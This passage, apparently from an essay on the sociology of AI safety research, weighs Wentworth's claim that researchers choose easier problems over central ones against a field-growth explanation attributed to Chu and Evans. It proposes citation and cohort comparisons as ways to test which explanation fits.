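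Wentworth's complaint applies less well to interpretability, the largest topic. In the discussion, he exempted it from the worst of his criticism and thought it could plausibly solve the central problems if researchers had about ten times longer than he expects. Its large share of papers therefore doesn't show how many researchers are choosing easier problems over the central ones. The post doesn't try to prove that most work is misdirected, and readers remain divided. In reviews a year later, one gave it −4 points and another gave it +4.

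Wentworth may be right, but his explanation differs from the 2021 hypothesis. Selection for quick results would be just as strong in a field of fifty people with six-month grants, because it depends on what funders can see, not on how much there is to read. Longer grants and credit for reporting failed attempts might help, but publishing fewer papers would not unless funders also changed what they reward.

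Wentworth's explanation also predicts that researchers write few papers on the hardest problems, because they give up or lose their funding first, while Chu and Evans's predicts that researchers write such papers but few people notice them. To test this, someone could choose a problem that Wentworth considers central, count the papers about it, and compare their citations with those of other safety papers of the same age. Finding only a few papers, with ordinary citation counts, would fit his explanation, while a steady supply of sound papers with few citations would fit overload or crowding.

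Growth could still contribute to the selection that Wentworth describes by bringing in many people who need results quickly. Following individual researchers would help test this, as it did in electrical engineering. If people who joined before 2020 stayed with their problems while newcomers chose easier ones, recruitment would be the more likely cause. If the earlier researchers also switched to easier problems, the cause would have to be something that affected everybody, such as funding, the arrival of models worth experimenting on, or the number of papers.
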